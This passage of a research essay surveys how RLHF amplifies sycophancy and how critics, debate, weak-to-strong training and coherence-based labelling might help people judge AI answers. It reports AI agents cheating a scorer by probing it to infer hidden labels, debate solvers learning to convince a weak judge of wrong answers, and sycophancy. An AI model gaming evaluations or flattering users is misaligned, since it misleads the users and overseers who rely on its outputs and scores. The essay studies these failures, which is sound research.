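Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose opinions weren't part of the reward, said the model felt slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed their judgement and launched it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train the model, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and has since said it will add one.

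This is at most indirect evidence about paid labellers. A user rates an answer to their own question, often about their own plans or beliefs, and nobody tells them what to look for. OpenAI screened the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat. A labeller judging a stranger's conversation also has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but knows less about the user's situation.

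Paid labellers don't escape the problem entirely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that an analysis of existing preference data found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. It also states that training will amplify this preference when, among the answers the starting model already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to get a higher learned reward.

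Even a slight preference among labellers for answers that agree with the user can make a trained model agree much more often. If half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and labellers choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, the best policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 would agree with the user 88% of the time.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in real models comes about this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, and says it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two is responsible.

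## Can AI assistance help people judge answers they could not judge alone?

The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues worked without help and often accepted incorrect programs. Another AI model could have read the code with them. Such help is a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work they couldn't judge reliably alone. Researchers have had models point out flaws in an answer, argue for rival answers in front of a judge, and teach people a strategy until they can use it themselves.

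Each of these has helped people in at least one experiment, but most of the evidence is about catching mistakes. A labeller who prefers rereading to self-testing also needs to learn that an answer is better than it looks, and there is much less evidence that AI assistance can help with that.

### Pointing out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to list everything wrong with summaries of stories and articles. Some labellers also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. Other labellers had written some of the summaries to contain a subtle flaw. People found these flaws 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it, and those with help spent only slightly longer on each summary.

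Assistance barely changed the proportion of criticisms that were false alarms. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. They could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they had inserted it themselves. CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF.

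Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the code contained ChatGPT's own errors rather than inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than they did, but it also invented problems much more often. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than people working alone and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did.

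The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of these reviews found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second labellers re-rated flawless answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed a critique that was wrong.

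A critic can help a good but unfamiliar answer indirectly, by exposing the flaws in its rival. If the critic points out that rereading makes Spanish words feel familiar without checking whether the student can recall them, the labeller might switch to the self-testing plan. But a critic reviewing the self-testing plan could correctly say that it will feel slow and discouraging, which would strengthen the labeller's existing objection. Neither experiment asked a model to point out strengths that people had missed. With help, labellers in the summary experiment rated the model's own answers 4.9 out of 7 on average, down from 5.6. This is an improvement only if the earlier ratings were too generous.

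Critics don't report every flaw their models can detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could recognise a poor answer without explaining why it was poor. Because of the expense, McAleese and colleagues never trained a model on the assisted labels to see whether it improved. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, and training amplifies biases of that kind.

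### When people copy the assistant

An AI assistant can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed people different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. They focused on 280 sentences from Gemini's answers for which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these sentences correctly, while people working alone judged about 69% correctly.

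Accuracy rose significantly only when people saw a list of search results and quotations from web pages without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. Their overall accuracy was then 73.3%. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was correct, and people did no worse when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached about 86% when the verdict was correct but did worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

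Quotations can help people see merit as well as flaws, since someone who doubts a true sentence may find a source that supports it. They would probably help a labeller judge self-testing too, because the labeller could read about experiments on it, but an assistant can't look up evidence for a strategy that nobody has tried.

The benefit also faded after the raters had practised. The same pool's unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then made no significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate. Raters using the quotations checked around 15 sentences an hour, or one about every four minutes.

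Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem on a wider range of tasks, including detecting lies and spotting unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Some participants saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short argument for it. Others worked through a task that Google's Gemini had divided into parts, mostly with suggested answers filled in.

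| | No help | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Divided task (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

These figures use the most common answer among three people. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

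Sometimes Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was correct. The list was in random order and didn't show which candidate Sonnet preferred. In these cases, among people who chose a listed candidate, only 11% picked the correct one on the lie-detection questions and 16% on a set of questions about emotional conversations, which is worse than choosing at random. Seeing the right answer with an argument for it was not enough, apparently because people tended to prefer the same wrong answers as Sonnet.

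### Two models argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person decides which answer is right. Unlike a critique, this means that one model argues for the unfamiliar answer. They argued that it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Suppose a false answer rests on ten claims, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. Picking at random, the judge has a 10% chance of finding the wrong claim, but an opposing debater who knows the subject can point to it. A debater attacking a true answer has to persuade the judge that a sound claim is wrong. The debater with the correct position loses this advantage if the judge can't tell whether the disputed claim is true.

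Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and could quote the story. A program marked quotations that matched the text as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

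Human judges chose the correct answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after talking to a single adviser, and 88% after a debate. A persuasive adviser can mislead more easily when nobody contradicts it. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate with debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

These results are strong, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered at least 89% of such questions correctly, so the debate mostly made up for the judges not having read them. By contrast, a labeller who undervalues a strategy may already have the whole plan in front of them. Khan and colleagues also say that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence, because otherwise the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different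 story.

When judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Debate can therefore introduce a new kind of error, in which a good strategy loses because its advocate doesn't explain it well.

### Debates without a hidden text

Results are weaker when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

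Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those who questioned a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate therefore seems to have corrected some false beliefs, which is what a labeller with a blind spot would need. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement. The percentages imply that this group had 92 judges, and with that number 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is firmer when the group is combined with people who read the same debates before a group discussion, since 61.3% of the combined judges chose correctly.

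Judges' confidence helped to show which judgements to trust. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy. AI judges had mixed results, and debate made some of them less accurate.

Debate has not helped people in several experiments. Carro and colleagues note that short debates did not help people answer reading questions in early experiments. Jain and colleagues also found no improvement from a one-round debate in which people saw a case for and a case against each sentence. The debate didn't mislead people either, perhaps because they ignored it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which debate succeeded most often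 for a given gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

Debate takes longer than ordinary labelling but need not be prohibitively expensive. Judges for Khan and colleagues spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of more than nine minutes each. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid people $4.50 to judge one debate, plus 50 cents if they were right. At the basic rate, one verdict on each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would cost about $150,000. That is less than a third of what Lambert describes as a small contract for preference data, so a large company could afford several verdicts per prompt.

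### Can a persuasive debater win with a false answer?

Liu and colleagues had AI models debate who was guilty in detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical tricks: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim that influenced how everything after it came across. The side using the trick was sometimes right about the culprit and sometimes wrong.

Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. No single trick had a significant effect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an ordinary debater who happened to use jargon might have less influence. A model trained to win could have more influence. Only one side used the tricks in each debate. If both debaters used them equally well, the effects might cancel out, although the judge would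 then have to decide between two misleading speeches.

People who know little about a question seem to be the easiest to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models argued for true and false claims. When people weren't confident in their initial answers, the models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Labellers judging a strategy beyond their knowledge will mostly lack confidence, and those who are confident may be wrong. In the experiments, 45% of the initial answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

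Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because the debaters learn which arguments persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using an AI model weaker than the debaters as the judge. One copy of the trained model solved a mathematics problem, another copy criticized the solution, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

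Without the critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. Avoiding the later fall matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

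This only worked once the researchers had limited the length of the criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. A labeller who marks down a good strategy makes the same error, but here the assistant caused it. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. When the judge was even weaker, adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for the judge's weakness.

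### Teaching people the strategy

Critiques and debates deal with one answer at a time. If people could learn the strategy itself, they might recognize it wherever it appeared.

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether people can learn from a machine something they would hardly ever find by themselves. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, where each link added or subtracted points from their score. Most people avoided losses, but the best strategy was to accept small losses at the start to reach links worth 400 points each. In one network, always taking the largest immediate reward earned 1,600 points, while the best route earned 2,650.

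The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of the previous generation's players, chose a player to learn from, then watched and copied that player's moves before trying the network themselves. The learning phase lasted about five minutes. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had already practised on 1,000 networks.

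In the all-human groups, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from them. In all 15 groups that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In nine of those groups, people in the last generation still used it, although they had never watched a machine. About 30% to 50% of people in each generation could describe the strategy in writing, so many understood what they were copying.

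This is the clearest evidence that people can come to appreciate a strategy that looks bad at first. But these people could see how many points each player had scored, and a labeller usually lacks that kind of help. In the generation after the machines, 90% of people chose to learn from a machine. In simulations where learners picked a teacher at random, the benefit of including machines disappeared. Without the scores, people might have copied a machine with a worse strategy just as readily, or ignored the good one because it began with losses.

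In a harder test, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play far better than people. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new puzzles. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new puzzles than in the first set. With so few players, it is hard to separate learning the concept from practice or luck. The players were also among the best in the world, so the result is weak evidence about whether an ordinary labeller could learn as much.

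A larger body of evidence comes from Go, where anyone has been able to study with superhuman programs since 2017. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 100,000 professional games and concluded that players' decisions had improved since these programs appeared, partly because they had become more inventive. The researchers scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after an AI's preferred move, both as estimated by the AI.

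A competitive Go player disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* The 2023 analysis covers only the first 60 moves of games that usually last around 240, and earlier research using a very similar measure had found no improvement after move 60. The player thinks professionals have just memorized the AI's opening sequences, since they play most of the opening from memory.

Shin and colleagues had rejected memorization as an explanation because players also improved in positions that had never occurred in the database. The Go player replies that people memorize patterns in separate corners of the board, so a position can be new as a whole even when every corner is familiar. One of the player's practice games reached a new position on move 7, but neither side played an unmemorized move until at least move 36.

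The objection is persuasive about openings, although it rests on one player's experience, not on a count of the moves professionals play from memory. The lack of improvement later in the game is weaker evidence that professionals learned nothing. Once one side is almost certain to win, even a fairly bad move barely changes its chances, so the measure could miss some progress.

Memorization would still help a labeller reward the strategies they had been taught. But someone had to know that those strategies were good before teaching them, and a labeller who had only memorized them would be no better at judging unfamiliar ones.

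## Can a model learn past the mistakes in its labels?

AI assistance is meant to improve people's judgements. Other methods use human labels even though some will be wrong, or use no human labels, and rely on what the model learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data included books and papers about memory, it probably contained plenty of evidence for self-testing, and the right training might lead the model to use that evidence even if most labellers choose rereading.

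In several experiments, models that already had the relevant knowledge did something like learning past the mistakes in their labels. It is much less clear what happens when a model lacks that knowledge, or when something other than the truth is easier to draw out of it.

### AI labels in place of human ones

The simplest change is to have another model do the labelling. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles (the constitution), and an AI model judges which of two answers follows them better. Its choices then train the reward model, as human choices would. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

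People still contribute a great deal. They write the principles and wrote most of the text the judge learned from, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that Constitutional AI still starts with a round of RLHF. A principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't mention self-testing, so the choice between the two study plans depends on what the judge has learned about good study advice. It may choose better than the labellers, because its training text includes research that most of them have never read. But that text also includes a lot of advice to reread your notes, which could mislead it.

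An AI judge may inherit people's blind spots if its developers trained it on human preferences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls this inevitable for judges fine-tuned on human evaluations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had GPT-4o choose between two answers to each of about 2,000 requests, ten times per request, and trained a Llama model on the majority choices. The Llama model then agreed with the majority of a four-person panel 65.2% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on single human labels. The researchers suggest that human preference data may have limited GPT-4o's judgement. Another possible explanation is that the answers were hard to tell apart, but a method that used no human labels reached 68.0% on the same test.

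AI judges also have biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and a much smaller judge changed 32%.

Judge models are also biased towards models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers from 39 models. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

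Their measure of similarity builds on an older one, which asks how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected if the mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed rate is 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

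In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a separate study of more than 350 models with a similar result. A panel of AI judges could therefore share a blind spot, just as a panel of labellers can. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing judges from different model families didn't by itself make their errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

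### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Faulty labels may still be useful if a model can learn what the labeller meant without copying the mistakes. OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human labeller. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could perform without the labelling mistakes.

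They scored each experiment by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how far the larger model, or student, gets from its teacher's level towards that ceiling. EleutherAI, a research group that has studied the same method, writes it as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

In one test the teacher was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which identified 56.6% of pictures correctly. A newer vision model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from the correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, it gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points it gained with correct labels, a PGR of about 0.42. A student that copied AlexNet perfectly, mistakes included, would have had a PGR of 0.

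The main experiments used language models. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions, the largest student typically recovered about a quarter of the gap when it learned from the smallest teacher. Adding a term called the confidence loss to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. This term replaces each label with a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own answer. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually makes up 75% of the mixture.

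Suppose the teacher's label gives self-testing a 30% chance of being the better plan, but the student picks self-testing. The training target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. If the student picked rereading instead, the target would be about 8%. The method therefore helps if the student tends to be right where the teacher is wrong, and does harm otherwise.

Results were much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which answers ChatGPT's labellers had preferred. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training them first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment raised recovery to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

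The "correct" labels for this task were the labellers' own choices, so even a PGR of 1 couldn't show that a student had learned to avoid errors that people share.

The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is, because large models were surprisingly bad at copying small models' mistakes. They may be much better at copying people's mistakes, since they learn from so much human writing. The OpenAI team tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then easily copy the teacher, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. If a reward model can easily predict that people will mark down self-testing, it may well learn to do the same.

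### What the student gets from the teacher

Weak labels could help by drawing out what the student already knows, or by teaching it something new. OpenAI's researchers emphasized the first explanation. Goel and colleagues looked for both effects, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the same question sets. Before this training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and the teachers 79.2%. After training on the teachers' labels, the students averaged 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for students trained on the correct answers.

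The trained students were right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the student trained on correct answers got right. Those gains must have come from the student's own knowledge. The trained students were also right on 42.2% of the questions that only the teacher got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of those answers may have been right by chance, since a model can guess correctly on a borderline question. But students also gained more when their mistakes differed more from the teacher's, which suggests that a labeller who knows less overall can still contribute something.

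Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can draw out existing knowledge in simple two-layer networks. In their setting, the reward for a task depends on one direction in a very large space, and pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller space with $s$ dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student then needs about $s^{3/2}$ examples to find the direction (1,000 if $s$ is 100), however large the full space is.

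The proof assumes that the teacher has found nearly the right direction, and doesn't guarantee that the student will find it more precisely than the teacher did. It therefore applies to a labeller with roughly the right idea about studying, but not to one who believes that rereading works better.

A student can also do well on one set of preferences and badly on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on a weaker model's labels for one dataset and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but a slightly negative PGR on another, meaning it did worse than its teacher there.

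PGR can reach such absurd values when the teacher's score is almost equal to the ceiling. If the ceiling is only 0.1 points above the teacher, a student that beats the teacher by 1.5 points has a PGR of 15.

Le and colleagues got better transfer by penalizing changes to the student's internal representations during training. This increased one student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but another student trained this way still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher. So correct labels about practising the piano may not be enough to teach a reward model about vocabulary, even if the same principle applies to both.

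### Nine Claude agents on the same problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much higher PGR on preference data in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat preference task, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a four-billion-parameter one as the student. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

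The post doesn't say which method scored 0.97. The best one it describes scored 0.93, and it works roughly as follows:

1. It shows the student each pair of answers in both orders and looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which "the first is better" and "the second is better" come out as confident opposites. This technique, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs no labels.
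2. The direction doesn't reveal which end means "better", so the method picks the end that matches most of the teacher's labels.
3. It trains the student mainly on the examples where the direction and the teacher agree.
4. It tries small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places.
5. It repeats all this 16 times and combines the results.

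This method relies on the teacher's labels much less than ordinary training does. It uses them mostly to decide which end of the direction is good and which examples to trust. If labellers were right about most comparisons but usually wrong about vocabulary, the method would still pick the right end. If the direction tracked the quality of study advice, the method would also give little weight to the labels that favour rereading for vocabulary.

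But the 0.97 result is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison with people was uneven, because the agents had far more working time and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The training examples and part of the test came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, datasets that record human preferences, so matching those preferences doesn't show that the student avoided the mistakes people share.

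The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them cheated. Some changed a single prediction and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher altogether, and on a coding task, agents simply ran the programs.

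Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team disqualified entries that used such tricks. But the agents chose their honest methods partly by scores on the test data, so some of the methods' success may be specific to that data.

The methods were less reliable on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, apparently because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were poor there.

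The team also used Anthropic's production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and corrects the labels to match. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The improvement was half a point, which is within the margin of error. The team says Sonnet 4's own preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels, and suspects that a better way of asking for them would help. The team tried only this method on Sonnet 4, so the result doesn't show that the others would fail.

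### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues went further and removed the teacher. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together, then trains the model on them. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The first part measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for an example $x_i$ from the rest of the set. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the sum of the log probabilities is −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each label 50%, the sum is −2.77. The second part, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as rating self-testing as better than rereading in one label and worse in another. The second part is needed because labels are also easy to predict when they are all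 the same. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and chooses the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations and chooses the one with the highest score.
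4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but does so less and less often as the search goes on.
5. It repeats this, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has about an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps.

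A model trained on ICM's labels was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. The figures for judging solutions to school mathematics problems were 77.0% and 78.1%. Equally accurate labels with random errors gave worse results, so random errors don't explain this success.

The clearest case of a model outperforming human judges involved guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Five people were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as training on the correct answers, while prompting the model with the human labels did much worse. The model had presumably learned the relevant patterns in pretraining, but prompting it with the human labels didn't lead it to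 use them.

### Training an assistant without human labels

The researchers then used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant. For comparison, they trained another assistant using human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production.

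The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show which assistant people would have preferred, or whether following one assistant's advice would have led to better results.

But when the researchers tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult sets of questions, most of the reward models they tested scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The researchers explain that ICM can't get beyond the abilities the model already has. Human labels can contain mistakes, but they also contain information the model lacks.

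A deliberately impossible task illustrates this. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's notion of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A few human labels would have helped far more here than any amount of searching for coherence.

### Coherent labels can be wrong

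A set of labels can be coherent without being true. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer opinion questions. ICM's labels worked as well as real ones for prompting a model (71.7% accuracy against 71.2% on one dataset), though they didn't help for every country. So ICM can draw out what a group believes. If most students believe that rereading works, labels in favour of rereading could be just as coherent as labels in favour of self-testing.

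*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate and some forms of self-training all optimize the same kind of coherence, and proves that this works when the model's initial expectations already approximate the data well. If they don't, making the labels more coherent may just make the mistakes more consistent.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how badly such methods can go wrong. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model on problems people can label correctly in the hope that it will also judge harder ones correctly. Their easy problems were statements about which of two numbers was larger.

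The first difficulty arises when another feature stands out to the model more than truth does. The researchers took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

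The same thing happened with political statements. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. For study advice, the labels might match what most people would say rather than what is correct.

The second difficulty arises when nearly all the examples are of one kind. The researchers tested methods for detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, with training sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Random guessing would score 50%, and no method that used these training sets scored above 75%.

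Easy-to-hard training avoided the problem because it used only the number comparisons. It reached 87% with a large Llama model but only 67% with a smaller one. On mathematics, though, some methods did as well or better with an unbalanced training set in which every solution was wrong. A model's study plans may also be unbalanced, if almost all of them are conventional.

The third difficulty is that some questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, on which a good method should express little confidence. All the methods that didn't use correct labels for these examples were nearly as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. That would be a problem when judging a strategy nobody has tried, because developers couldn't tell a well-founded verdict from a guess.

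Combining several methods helped only partly. No method was reliable across the three challenges, and developers might not notice a failure, because they would use these methods where they had no correct answers to check against. But the study doesn't settle how well ICM or weak-to-strong training would do, because it didn't retrain the models and it replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, which repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels.

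### Learning from the easy cases

For the study plans, developers could use easy-to-hard generalization by leaving out the vocabulary comparisons, which labellers get wrong, and training the reward model only on questions about pianos and old exam papers. But they would need to know which comparisons to leave out, and mistakes that labellers share are hard to find by looking at the votes.

The method also has trouble with the hardest cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models usually improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones, rated 2000 and above, they did about the same as before training or slightly worse. They may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or they may have learned habits from the easy puzzles that didn't suit hard ones.

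### Could these methods reward a strategy the model lacks?

The methods in this group all produce labels or a reward model, neither of which can generate a new strategy. The policy still has to produce the strategy in one of its answers, and the judging model then has to identify it as good.

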